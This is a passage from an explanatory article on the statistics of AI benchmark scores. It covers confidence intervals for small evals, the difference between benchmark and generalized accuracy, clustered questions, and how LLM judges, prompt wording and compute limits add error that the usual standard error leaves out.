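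A difference can also be large and significant but have nothing to do with the models. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six different limits on computing resources such as memory. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one (p < 0.01). Generous limits prevented crashes and let the model use methods that needed more memory, such as installing large software packages. A company that tested its own model on better hardware than a rival's could therefore report a significant lead without having a better model. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points on leaderboards for tests like this until they know the models ran under the same conditions.

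## What work of 2025 and 2026 found about the formula's limits

### Evals with few questions

Miller's method needs many questions, but evals of expert work often have few because good questions are expensive. FrontierMath has roughly 300 problems, which more than 60 mathematicians helped create. MLE Bench has 75 machine-learning competitions, and AIME, a school mathematics contest that researchers also use as an eval, has 15 problems. In a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, Bowyer and colleagues argue that the usual 95% confidence interval is too narrow for evals with fewer than a few hundred questions.

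Bowyer and colleagues tested the formula's intervals by simulation, which let them set the true accuracy and check whether each interval contained it. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%. For each one, they generated 200 sets of right-or-wrong scores at each eval length (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). At 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it one and a half times as often as they should. They missed it more often on shorter evals. Bootstrap intervals, built from 10,000 resamples per set, also contained the true accuracy less than 95% of the time.

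The 92.5% is an average over easy and hard cases. With 100 questions, the exact coverage is 94% for a model with a true accuracy of 50%, but 88% for one with a true accuracy of 95%. The binary formula computes the standard error from the observed score, so near 100%, a score that is too high by luck also gets a standard error that is too small. If the 95% model scores 98%, its estimated standard error is 1.4 points instead of 2.2, and its interval starts at 95.3%, just above the true value.

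In the extreme case, a model answers all 30 questions correctly, and the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. The bootstrap gives the same result, because every resample contains 30 correct answers. If the model answers 27 correctly, the interval runs from 79% to 101%, which is impossible. Bowyer and colleagues found both problems in real results, on a 20-question test of tool use from the software company LangChain and on a 15-problem AIME exam from 2025.

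For binary scores they recommend either of two replacements. The Wilson interval, from 1927, contains every possible true accuracy θ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, using the standard error that θ itself implies, √(θ(1 − θ)/n). Take the model with 30 out of 30. If its true accuracy were 90%, the standard error would be 5.5 points and the score would be 1.8 standard errors too high, so 90% stays in the interval. If its true accuracy were 85%, the score would be 2.3 standard errors too high, so 85% drops out. Solving for the values of θ at the boundary gives

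$$CI_{\text{Wilson}} = \frac{\bar{s}+\frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The centre of this interval is roughly the score the model would have with two more right answers and two more wrong ones.

The other replacement is Bayesian. The researcher first assumes that every true accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. After the model answers k of n questions correctly, the true accuracy follows a Beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1, with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of this distribution.

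| Right answers | Usual interval | Wilson | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 30 | 100% to 100% | 89% to 100% | 89% to 100% |
| 27 of 30 | 79% to 101% | 74% to 97% | 74% to 96% |
| 131 of 164 | 74% to 86% | 73% to 85% | 73% to 85% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% | 88% to 92% | 88% to 92% |

The simulation is somewhat biased towards the Beta method, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. When they drew them from narrower distributions, the Beta intervals were too wide for short evals, but the excess width shrank quickly as the number of questions grew.

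Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared many methods on simulated scores and on small samples from real benchmark results. He recommends the Wilson interval for binary scores and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 questions. For partial credit, where the Wilson formula does not apply, he recommends an interval computed on a transformed scale so that it cannot go below 0% or above 100%. He also found that the Bayesian method Bowyer and colleagues proposed for comparing two models question by question performs worse beyond about 125 questions. His software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 questions.

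Neither replacement accounts for clusters of related questions. In a simulation of short evals with such clusters, Miller's clustered standard error also gave intervals that were too narrow. Only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own accuracy produced intervals with the right coverage.

None of this contradicts Miller's requirement of many questions, and he gives a formula for how many an eval needs to detect a given difference between two models:

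$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\omega^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here δ is the true difference and ω² is the variance of the question-by-question differences. The value 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting the difference at 80%. For a difference of 3 points and ω² = 1/9, the formula gives 969 questions. Miller concludes that new evals should have at least 1,000.

The 1/9 is an arithmetic slip. Miller assumes that scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5 between the models, which makes ω² equal to 1/12 and lowers the number of questions needed to about 730. But real right-or-wrong scores vary more than evenly spread ones. Wang's rule is that the difference between two models' scores varies about as much as a single model's scores. For two models that are right 80% of the time, this makes ω² about 0.16, and the eval needs about 1,400 questions,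 so Miller's round figure is not excessive.

Bowyer and colleagues accept the usual interval for long evals but deliberately name no length below which it fails. They would still use Wilson or Beta intervals everywhere, because these work as well as the usual interval on long evals and are just as easy to compute. For binary scores on independent questions, a reader can calculate a Wilson interval from any table in Miller's format.

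### One benchmark or all similar questions

Even a correct interval can describe a different quantity from the one the reader wants to know. In February 2026, NIST published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues that distinguishes two quantities a score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed questions of a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions, which Miller calls the super-population.

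Suppose an eval has 100 questions, and a model always solves the same 50 and never solves the rest. It scores 50% on every run, so its benchmark accuracy is 50% with no uncertainty. Miller's formula gives a standard error of 5 points and a 95% interval from 40% to 60%. That interval is right for generalized accuracy, because another 100 questions of the same kind might include 45 or 55 that the model can solve.

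Miller's variance formula has one part from the choice of questions and one from the randomness of the answers. For benchmark accuracy the questions stay the same, so only the second part remains. With K answers to each of n questions, the standard error is

$$SE_{\text{benchmark}} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{nK}}$$

where 𝔼 is now the average over the benchmark's own questions. The researcher needs at least two answers per question to estimate σ_i², the variance of the score on question i from one attempt to the next. A single run cannot show whether a model that got a question right would do so again.

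According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, the simple standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. The researchers tested 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and on two broader benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A company could therefore truthfully report a significant lead on the benchmark without having shown that its model is better at science questions in general.

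Two BIG-Bench Hard tasks show why the average score is not enough to calculate both errors. A group of models averaged about 83% on each. Their success varied more from question to question on the task about small tables of data, while their repeated answers to the same question were less consistent on the task about whether logical arguments are valid. With the same number of questions and one answer to each, the binary formula gives about the same standard error for both tasks, but the score on the logic task is a less certain measure of benchmark accuracy.

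NIST also recommends generalized linear mixed models, which estimate an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question. The mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than the simple formula, but they rely on more assumptions about the data.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the gap on programming problems. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. On average, a model passed or failed all five attempts on about 80% of the problems, so the results were close to the all-or-nothing example. Treating a model's 495 answers as independent would give an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the same 99. The correct interval for new problems is thus about four times as wide as the one for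 the fixed set.

Running each problem more times does little to narrow the interval around a model's expected score on new problems. Zhou and colleagues calculated that unlimited repetition would narrow it by 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. In Miller's example, where the chance of success varies evenly across questions, unlimited repetition would narrow it by 42%. The models ran at a setting that keeps their answers fairly consistent, so repetition could help more at settings where answers vary more.

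Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, recommends treating the problems as a fixed set when reporting results on a published benchmark or comparing two models on the same problems. Ye recommends Miller's target when the problems stand in for a wider population of tasks. A claim that a certain kind of training makes models better at reasoning is usually about that wider population.

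Few benchmark creators sample questions at random, which makes it harder to say which population a score generalizes to. Zhou and colleagues used the most recent public problems on LeetCode. They point out that these are a complete list from one period, not a random sample, and they call treating them as draws from a larger "super-population" "an idealisation". Under that idealisation, the standard error applies to any population from which the questions could plausibly have been drawn independently. It does not cover the error that arises if real programming work differs from LeetCode problems, and adding more LeetCode problems would not reduce that error.

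Questions that resemble each other too closely cause a different problem. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured it with GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each grade-school mathematics problem from a template. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and recorded one small model's score on each set. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. The simple 95% interval stayed about 13.5 points wide in both cases, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

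Miller would treat each template as a cluster. Qiu tried the bootstrap version of this, which resamples whole templates. It raised coverage to 93% with 20 templates but only to 85% with 10, because ten templates are too few to estimate how much templates differ. Qiu did better by using separate data to estimate how similar problems within a template are, then widening the simple interval accordingly. For average accuracy, this brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the sets with repeated templates.

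### Judges, prompts and computing resources

The standard error also leaves out the effect of choices that stay the same for every question. Many evals use a second language model as a judge to grade open-ended answers. If the judge is lenient, it raises the score on every question, and adding questions doesn't reduce the error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimates how much such choices matter. In simplified form, the variance of a score is

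$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{questions}}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judges}}}{M}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompts}}}{V}$$

where M is the number of judges and V is the number of ways the researcher words the prompt. Miller's formula estimates the first term. Messing's full version also has terms for combinations, such as a judge that is strict only on certain questions.

Suppose, for example, that scores have a standard deviation of 40 points across questions, and that the choice of judge moves the average with a standard deviation of 2 points. With 100 questions and one judge, the simple standard error, which counts only the variation across questions, is 4 points. The full one, which also counts the variation between judges, is 4.5, so a nominal 95% interval based on the simple standard error has 92% coverage. With 10,000 questions, the estimate is better because the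 full standard error falls to 2.0 points, but the simple one falls to 0.4 and coverage drops to 30%.

Messing found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, using three judge models and five prompt wordings in place of human voters. Intervals based on one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but only 78% with 2,000. In two other applications, rating the safety of chatbot answers and the political leaning of texts, the corrected standard errors were 2.1 to 3.3 times as large as the simple ones.

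The judges caused most of this in the safety data, which consisted of 141 answers from four chatbots. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 44% of the variance of the average, and their disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 17%. Prompt wording on its own contributed less than 0.5%. Messing projects that using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

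The correction matters much less for an eval that has an answer key and needs no judge. On MMLU, prompt effects contributed only 2.7% of the variance, and the simple intervals had too little coverage only in the two smallest samples, at 91% and 93%. That result depends on which prompts count as equivalent. Messing excluded a fifth wording that did not tell the models to answer with a letter, because many responses to it were cut off before the answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance to 70%.

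Messing's corrected intervals allow for judges the researcher did not use, so they are too wide for a reader who cares only about the average verdict of a particular panel. With three judges, the estimate of how much judges differ is also rough. MLCommons, the non-profit that publishes the safety benchmark, paid Messing's salary for the work.

Evals of AI agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks, have further sources of error, including the computing resources the agents are given. Anthropic found that these resources changed scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 6 points, mostly when the limits were generous. Under the strictest limits, 5.8% of attempts failed because of technical errors. Allowing three times the specified resources cut this rate to 2.1% but didn't significantly change the score, since most of those attempts would have failed anyway. Raising the limits further increased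 the score by almost 4 points, while technical errors fell by only 1.6 points. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

Anthropic warns that these effects come on top of binomial confidence intervals of 1–2 points. The sampling error for generalized accuracy is much larger. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so the binary formula gives a standard error of 5.3 points for a score near 50%. The benchmark's leaderboard also leaves this error out, because its intervals reflect only repeated runs of the same tasks. Messing reanalysed results for 17 models and found that the leaderboard's intervals did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When the intervals also accounted for the choice of tasks and for the harness (the software that gives a model its instructions and tools), they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

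Miller's standard error remains valid for performance under one fixed setup. Testing two models with the same judge, prompt and hardware removes any effect that shifts both scores equally, but not effects that favour one model over the other. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Messing estimates that the match between model and harness moves a model's score with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If these effects are independent, they give the difference between two models tested under a single harness a standard deviation of about 5 points, which adding tasks does not reduce.
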